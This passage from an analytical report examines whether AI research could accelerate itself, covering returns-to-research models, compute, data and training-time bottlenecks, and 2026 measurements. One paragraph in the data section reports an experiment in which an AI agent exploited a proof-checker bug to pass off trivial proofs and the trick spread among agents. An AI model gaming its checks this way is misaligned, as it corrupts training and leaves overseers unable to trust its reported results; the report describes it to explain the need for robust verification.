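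The timing of a judgment also biases it. A refusal to develop a technology counts as a success until somebody breaks it, so recent refusals may look more successful than they are. Difficulty is easy to underrate in older cases, because people tend to forget how hard a problem looked once engineers have solved it, and the years of delay then seem like a failure to try.

### Difficulty and choice together

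In many of these cases, difficulty and restraint can't be separated because each affected the other. Difficulty often made restraint easier to accept or enforce. The cost and size of nuclear plants gave inspectors something to monitor, and the danger of cloning gave legislators a reason to ban it. Restraint can also add to difficulty. Ouagrham-Gormley found that illegal programs learn more slowly because they have to hide, and a ban on geoengineering experiments would leave the field's remaining technical problems unsolved.

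Difficulty mostly determined when a technology first became possible. People overcame it by spending enough or making the right discovery, except in the case of fusion so far. Choice had more influence on what happened afterward, such as how many countries built nuclear weapons and what rules biologists worked under. Restraint lasted longest where people had a substitute or little to gain, and it was weakest between rivals who each feared that the other would go ahead. AI offers large gains to rivals who fear each other, which makes it a hard case for restraint. It also doesn't look much like fusion, because developers are already selling AI products.

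| Technology | How hard it was | Incentive | Who held back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Seemingly impossible until 1938, then very expensive | Very strong in wartime | A few physicists | The United States had a bomb by 1945 and the Soviet Union by 1949 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Much easier from the 1970s on | Strong for threatened countries, weaker for protected ones | Most countries able to build them | Nine countries have them, far fewer than Kennedy feared |
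| Fusion power | Extremely hard | Large but distant | Nobody | Nobody sells fusion electricity after seven decades |
| Biological weapons | Disputed, but harder than the usual story suggests | Doubtful | The United States from 1969, and most treaty members | The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | Feasible for skilled laboratories | Strong in science, later in business | Nearly all researchers, for months | Work resumed under safety rules |
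| Human cloning | Hard to do without terrible failures | Weak | Most scientists and many governments | No confirmed births |
| Heritable gene editing | Easy to attempt, hard to do safely | Moderate | Nearly all scientists | One team broke the norm in 2018, and three children were born |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably at least ten years away in 2024 | Modest | Leading researchers, since 2024 | Too early to tell |
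| Geoengineering | Uncertain without experiments | Possibly trillions of dollars a year | Scientists, environmental groups and governments | Very little testing |
| Nuclear power | Solved by the 1950s | Billions of dollars a year, with substitutes available | Some countries | Some closed their plants while others kept building |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Feasible for some diseases | Very large in a pandemic | Ethics boards and drug companies | COVID-19 vaccines reached the public through slower trials |

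## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

None of the technologies in that table could do research. If AI takes over AI research, progress will keep speeding up only if AI's research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Researchers have fitted a simple model from economics to the history of AI to study this question. Most of their central estimates point to acceleration, often by a small margin, but almost every uncertainty range also includes a slowdown.

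### A model of research that gets harder

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in the whole economy, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recount in *Estimating Idea Production*. For AI, let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that developers get from a fixed amount of compute. If a job that took 100 chips last year takes 50 this year, because of better software alone, A has doubled. Let R stand for research effort, such as the number of people or AI systems doing research. Then:

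Growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow only about 1.5 times as fast.

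The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency (A) doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β if the number of researchers stays the same. If β is 0.4, a team that was improving software by 10% a month will manage about 7.6% a month after one doubling.

Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research while the amount of compute stays the same. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Since R is proportional to A, we can replace R with A, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

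With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, it is 2^0.1, or 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% more time. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, they develop like this:

| Doubling of A | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 12.9 months |
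| 3rd | 9.1 months | 13.8 months |
| 6th | 6.0 months | 17.0 months |
| 11th | 3.0 months | 24.0 months |
| First ten together | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |

The two cases eventually diverge widely, but they are similar enough at first that the usual measurement errors would make them hard to tell apart after only two or three doublings.

### The returns to research effort

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the accelerating case above, where it is 1.5, and slows when r is below 1, as in the slowing case, where it is 0.8.

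We can estimate r from past progress, before AI does all the research. If people do the research and A grows at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers must be offsetting the growing difficulty. In the model, this happens only if A grows r times as fast as R. So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. For example, if research effort in a field doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, r was 2.

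An r above 1 doesn't cause an explosion by itself. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5, much higher than most estimates for AI software. Chip progress stayed steady anyway, because better chips didn't add researchers. The value of r doesn't determine whether progress accelerates or slows until the technology supplies its own researchers.

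An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a comfortable pace either. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that r is 0.7 and that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the second takes 41 days and the fifth takes 100. Even so, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might roughly match the yearly progress of AI in early 2025 from all sources, including more and better chips. Progress would be slowing, but the systems making it would already be able to do everything an AI researcher does.

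### Estimates from the history of software

Computer chess has some of the best records of software progress. Between 2013 and 2024, programmers improved Stockfish, a free chess program, so that it needed less and less computation to play equally well. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess at 0.83, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. If chess programs had been able to improve themselves, their progress would probably have faded.

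In chess, output is easy to measure but research effort is not. A researcher could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nobody, and faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues hoped to use the data to choose between such measures. But they found that often no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. That is implausible, so the data must be too weak to show how much effort matters.

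In 2025, Forethought collected estimates of r for other kinds of software. The central values were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate for AI to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of compute. These adjustments were judgments rather than measurements, and each could change r by a factor of about two.

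The most cited estimates now come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, a catalog of research. For output, they used existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. They estimated λ and β with Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

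The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the estimate was 1.89, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1.07 and 3.21 if the model is right. For image recognition, it was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning was the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language model range lies entirely above 1.

Paper counts leave out a lot of relevant research. Many language models use residual connections, for example, a technique that came largely from work on image recognition, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind those models. Much of the work at frontier developers also never becomes a paper.

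Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two thirds of the weight because it took up about two thirds of the research budget. Software efficiency improved about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, while the combined inputs doubled 1.7 times a year, so r is about 0.96. Their estimate for the same kind of AI is thus either 1.9 or slightly less than 1, depending on what they count as effort.

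### A tenfold faster pace within 18 months

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from paper counts to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the last. They start from an estimate that better software alone now doubles efficiency every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

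The nine doublings would take more than three years at today's pace. They would make software about 500 times as efficient on the same chips, and r would have to stay constant throughout.

Two fields with the same r can accelerate at very different speeds, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic, though they hope the ratio is more reliable than its parts. If we keep the ratio but lower λ to 1, the highest value in the usual form of the model, the same calculation gives a tenfold acceleration in 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.6, it takes 37 months. That would still be extraordinary, but it would leave about twice as much time to notice and respond.

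Chan and colleagues could also be too cautious about the starting point. They assume that progress is still at today's pace when AI takes over the last of the research, and that it accelerates only after that. Forethought roughly guessed that the sudden growth of the research workforce would first shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months.

### Capability and efficiency

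The basic model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

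Tadepalli avoids this by dividing AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

Suppose that research consists of 100 tasks, that AI can do 90 of them, and that nobody adds compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its 90 tasks almost instantly, but people still take just as long to do the other ten. If only capability improves, AI takes over the last ten tasks as well, but the same compute has to cover all 100 and can't run any more AI researchers than before. Research can't keep accelerating in either case. Capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research effort, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1.

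Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency by combining four measures of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight went to the falling cost of getting a given score on a test of graduate-level science, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Overall, efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of frontier developers grew about 2.4-fold. These rates imply returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

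Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He calculates from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

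Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on ranges that one researcher chose from noisy data, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust result is that returns to efficiency were the weaker kind in 80% of the combinations. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. So the most useful thing to measure is how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling.

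Anyone who wanted to prevent an explosion would have to hold down only one of the two kinds of returns. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the returns for efficiency by about 6% would be enough, however fast capability improved. The reduction would have to be much larger if the true value were near the top of the range.

Tadepalli's model has important gaps. It covers the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments use. It also assumes that AI never takes over every task. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would treat that only as extra efficiency on one task, although some forecasters expect such judgment to drive an explosion.

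### How quickly improvements feed back

The basic model also has the odd consequence that, in the accelerating case in the table, all future doublings together take less than eight years, so A would become infinite within that time. Nobody who works on these models seems to believe that this would happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) connects this result with the assumption that every improvement feeds back at once.

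In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, developers have to build it into the next system, and that system has to start work before it can find another. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. Whether growth is merely very fast or reaches infinity by a certain date depends on the generation time.

Suppose that every round doubles A. The first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Any number of rounds takes less than 24 months in total, so A passes every finite level within two years. Now suppose instead that no round can take less than a month. After the first four rounds, which take 22.5 months, A doubles once a month. It then grows about 4,000-fold a year, but it remains finite and its growth rate stops rising.

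Ord proves that whenever improvement comes in separate rounds, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Bigger improvements per round can't make up for a generation time that stops shrinking. Ord also finds that growth can easily be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by a fixed date, though economists' models had mostly suggested otherwise. For example, if an AI system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, its growth rate would be rising, but nobody could conclude from this that it would reach infinity.

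Generation times for AI vary widely. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, a better method of pretraining takes months, and an AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. AI progress would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and the generation time fell. Once the generation time couldn't fall any further, growth would continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off near some limit. The minimum generation time would end the acceleration well before progress stopped, perhaps at a pace far beyond anything people could manage. Ord suggests that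 governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times.

### Why the true value of r could be different

The value of r can't stay above 1 forever, because it has to fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI takes over all the research. Even the low end would leave plenty of room for the 500-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' projection.

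But this range is an assumption, and nobody has observed the limit. One argument for a distant limit is that people were probably just the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible, so there is no reason to expect software to run out of improvements soon after it matches them. Ord lists several ways progress could stall earlier, such as a lack of training data on some subjects, or limits of neural networks that a better, undiscovered design would not have.

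The model also assumes that doubling A doubles the effective research workforce. This is true if A measures how efficiently AI runs, because developers can then run twice as many copies. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates for AI mostly measure how efficiently developers can train an AI model, and more efficient training produces a better model rather than more copies. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. If doubling training efficiency added only about 40% to the effective workforce, the relevant r for language models would be half of 1.89, which is slightly below 1. If it quadrupled the workforce, r would be nearly 4. The higher figure isn't absurd, because a brilliant researcher can sometimes do what no number of mediocre ones could.

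An explosion would also take the model far outside the conditions that economists have tested it in. They developed it for research effort and productivity that grow by a few percent a year. In the model, a large enough research workforce can achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't do that, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

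The most serious problem is probably that compute grew throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on. Tadepalli cites a study of language models that separated the two kinds of gains by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Developers who kept using 2012 levels of compute would have gained little from most of those changes.

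Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for two thirds of research input and stops growing, a simple correction divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. The correction may be too large, since it isn't clear how much compute experiments need, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got divergent results from two versions of their model.

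Ho and Whitfill think better evidence will have to come from experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign researchers different amounts of compute and see how many useful improvements each group finds. Developers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The most important of these tests would require a frontier training run, which very few organizations can afford.

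The assumption of fixed compute also serves only to isolate what software could do by itself. Developers are still buying more chips, so even if r is below 1, progress needn't fade as long as compute grows fast enough to make up the difference.

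## Whether compute, data, power or time will hold AI back

Models in which AI research speeds itself up mostly leave out what researchers need besides their own effort. Even a million AI researchers would need chips for their experiments, data to train models on, electricity, and time for training runs to finish. If one of these grew slowly enough, it could hold back everything else.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

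If nobody can speed up a tenth of a job, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a share f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

| Share of work that stays slow | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
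| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Speeding up the fast parts of AI development soon stops helping, because the slower parts limit the overall pace. But a limit of ten times today's pace would still allow ten years of progress at today's rate in a single year. A bottleneck can therefore prevent endless acceleration and still leave progress uncomfortably fast.

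Bottlenecks already limit how much AI speeds up its own development. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Progress sped up less because engineering is only part of researchers' work, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the job the same way. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as they used to. If coding had been half of their work, and each advance still needed as much other work as before, they could have used at most twice as much code. So either much of the extra code is worth little, or the engineers now use code to replace other work, for example by building two designs instead of debating which is better. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have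 more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good as the old. That assumption is generous given Favaro and Clark's doubts about the code figure, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Compute for experiments

Whether a shortage of compute would stall AI research depends on how far good thinking can replace it. A restaurant with one small oven can serve more people by hiring cooks to make soups and salads, but a pizzeria can't, because every pizza has to go in the oven. Economists would call cooks and ovens substitutes in the restaurant and complements in the pizzeria. AI researchers who are short of compute could choose their experiments more carefully and run them on smaller models, which would make compute and researchers substitutes. But if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute, they are complements, and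 a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu used the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether compute can replace researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, so if it can replace them, the companies should have bought far more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 means the two are substitutes, and one below 1 means they are complements. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

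In the baseline version of the model, which counts all research compute alike, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. At that value, the two would be strong substitutes, and whether progress accelerates would depend on r.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean the two inputs are perfect complements.

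In the model, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as a field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. But it makes a great difference how far below 1 the elasticity is. Suppose that compute and researchers matter equally today, that compute stays fixed, and that the number of AI researchers grows without limit. Their model then sets these limits on total research effort:

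| Elasticity of substitution | Most that research effort can grow |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | Without limit |

At 0.9 compute would technically be a bottleneck, but developers might not notice it until research had sped up enormously.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of possible frontier-sized experiments never changed, so the estimate of −0.10 is especially fragile. They report qualitatively similar results from their checks, but one way of recalculating the price of compute lowered the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

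The two versions differ on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a test on a model a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But if the largest models grow tenfold and the tests have to grow with them, the same chips can run only a tenth as many. Researchers can avoid this loss only if they keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small models already work, and that AI researchers might improve the methods.

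Past innovations give mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute would slow AI progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Both changes help more at large scale, so someone who could run only small experiments might have underrated them. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers may have used more compute than they needed. If compute became scarce, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier.

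A middle position is that compute and researchers can partly replace each other. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labor alone then makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. But a company has good reason to buy more compute when its researchers become more productive, and once Tadepalli counts that compute, AI's share falls below half. If this is right, AI assistance would have accelerated Anthropic considerably less without the extra compute.

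### Data

Developers' demand for text is growing faster than people write new text worth training on. Chan and colleagues rely on a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

Models can generate more training text, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that performance levels off and even declines when developers repeatedly train new models on unselected output. Developers get better results by letting a model attempt a problem many times and training on only the good attempts. If a model solves a hard programming problem once in a hundred tries, a thousand tries will produce about ten correct solutions. After training on those, it may succeed once in twenty. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself and learning from the moves that a search had found.

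This method needs an easy way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Computers can check proofs and programs, but checking a thousand ideas about how a cell works may require a thousand experiments, each of which takes weeks and may give an unclear answer. A shortage of data is therefore likely to slow AI more in biology than in mathematics or programming. AI research is more like programming because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents can quickly test a change to an AI system and see whether it helped. This makes a shortage of data less likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

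Automatic checks also have bugs, and a model that makes enough attempts may find them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. Training on such "proofs" would have taught a model to cheat. So developers who replace human text with checked attempts still have to build checks that stronger models can't fool, and nobody yet knows how to do that for open-ended work.

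Better algorithms can also get more out of existing data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as more data, in which case a data shortage may never become a bottleneck.

### The time that training takes

Training runs for frontier models can take three months or more, and developers can't apply the lessons of one run to the next until it finishes. Epoch AI found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense.

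A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, which leaves more time for training, or start late, which allows the use of better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money, so waiting a year multiplies the value of each day of training by about 4.05. For a run of T years, the total is proportional to:

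T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T is 1/ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. A developer who started earlier would end up behind a rival who waited. If Epoch AI's trends continue, training runs will reach this length in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers will soon have to replace that contribution with more chips or accept slower growth.

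Training time is a weaker limit on an intelligence explosion, because the best length for a training run shrinks as progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumes, the same formula would give a best length of about one month. Developers would have a strong reason to train more often, but a one-month run does only about an eighth as much computing as an 8.6-month run on the same chips. They could also keep improving an existing model with reinforcement learning and better tools instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go.

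### Work that resists automation

In 16 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers mentioned something that could limit automated AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas.

Two of them thought the real difficulty was validation, since AI can easily produce a thousand ideas but may fail to identify the good one. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize those few, and a model trained on typical ideas may learn to favor them. A more optimistic researcher at a frontier company argued that once a model can reliably rank its own answers, people no longer need to do it, which removes one of the largest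 constraints on progress.

AI has taken over much more of the work since these interviews, but not all of it. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

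By Amdahl's law, even a few tasks like these can limit the overall speed-up. But the slow share of the work can shrink. If it falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5% in successive years, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay slow the longest.

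### Chips, electricity and money

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how far developers could scale up training given limits on electricity, chip production, data, and the speed of moving information between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chip production were the tightest limits.

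Spending has since grown at roughly the rate such a forecast required. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The industry's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Its capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold, because that work also depends on memory and communication between chips.

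Investment in AI hardware has historically grown 2.5-fold a year, but it can't keep growing that fast for more than a few years unless AI makes the economy itself grow at an unprecedented rate. Tom's Hardware expected Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon to make $725 billion of capital investments in 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2030, close to the whole yearly output of the American economy.

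The shortage already affects other buyers. In a December 2026 article on rising phone prices, Android Authority cited the market research firm IDC as saying that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory chip capacity. Factories, power plants and transmission lines also take years to build, and larger projects take longer. Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year of waiting. If its recent growth rate continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

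Frontier developers can get more compute without waiting for more chips to be built. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. These companies could outbid other users for some of the rest. They could also divert chips from serving their own customers. Genewein and colleagues think an AI company could run 20 times as many automated researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work. The company would lose revenue, but ten of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same trade-off as a reason to keep the strongest models for internal research.

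AI would also keep improving if spending leveled off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Progress would become slow only if algorithms stopped improving too.

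### How little compute the models of 2026 used

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably fewer operations. A reply to that post suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26.

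Outsiders had expected much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had already passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, and projected that about 30 models would pass that level by the start of 2027. The training run it thought feasible by 2030 would use 2,000 times that many operations. Anthropic therefore reached the frontier while staying far below the physical limits that people had studied.

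Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He expects progress to keep accelerating as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a rough calculation shows how that is consistent with the disclosure. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs between $140 million and $210 million, at most about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. Most of its compute must go to uses other than the final training of each model, such as experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. A shortage of chips would therefore reduce how many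 ideas Anthropic could test long before it prevented the company from training a model.

The disclosure also weakens Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result, in which experiments become a bottleneck because the largest training runs keep growing. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with runs that hardly grow, while its spending on compute rises fourfold a year, it can run more near-frontier experiments every year. Other developers may be less efficient, as Anthropic believes.

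### Scarcity in China

Chinese developers offer a natural experiment, since American export controls have kept them short of the best chips for years. Huawei, their main domestic supplier, lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing from each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total computing output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, so Epoch AI expects Chinese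 developers to keep preferring Western chips.

Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that put the best openly downloadable models, most of them Chinese, four months behind the best closed ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to only about a twofold shortage.

The small amount of compute used to train recent Claude models may help explain this. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger center's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and its power use at 170 megawatts. If its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's, it could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, using roughly $10 million of electricity. A country that knows how to train a model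 on the scale of most of Anthropic's can therefore have enough compute to do so, even with far less than the United States has.

The experiment is imperfect because Chinese developers use many foreign chips, so their shortage is less severe than Huawei's output suggests. They can also study published methods, train on American models' answers and skip approaches that have failed for others, much as the physicists in the Livermore experiment benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb was possible. Their success is good evidence that scarce compute doesn't keep followers far behind, but much weaker evidence about a shortage that affected everyone, because the leading developers would have nobody to copy.

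## What the measurements of 2026 show

The main measures that developers and outside researchers published in 2026 show no slowdown, though one should be visible if rising difficulty were already slowing AI progress. Progress was steady on some measures and sped up on others, and researchers disagree about how much it sped up and why.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

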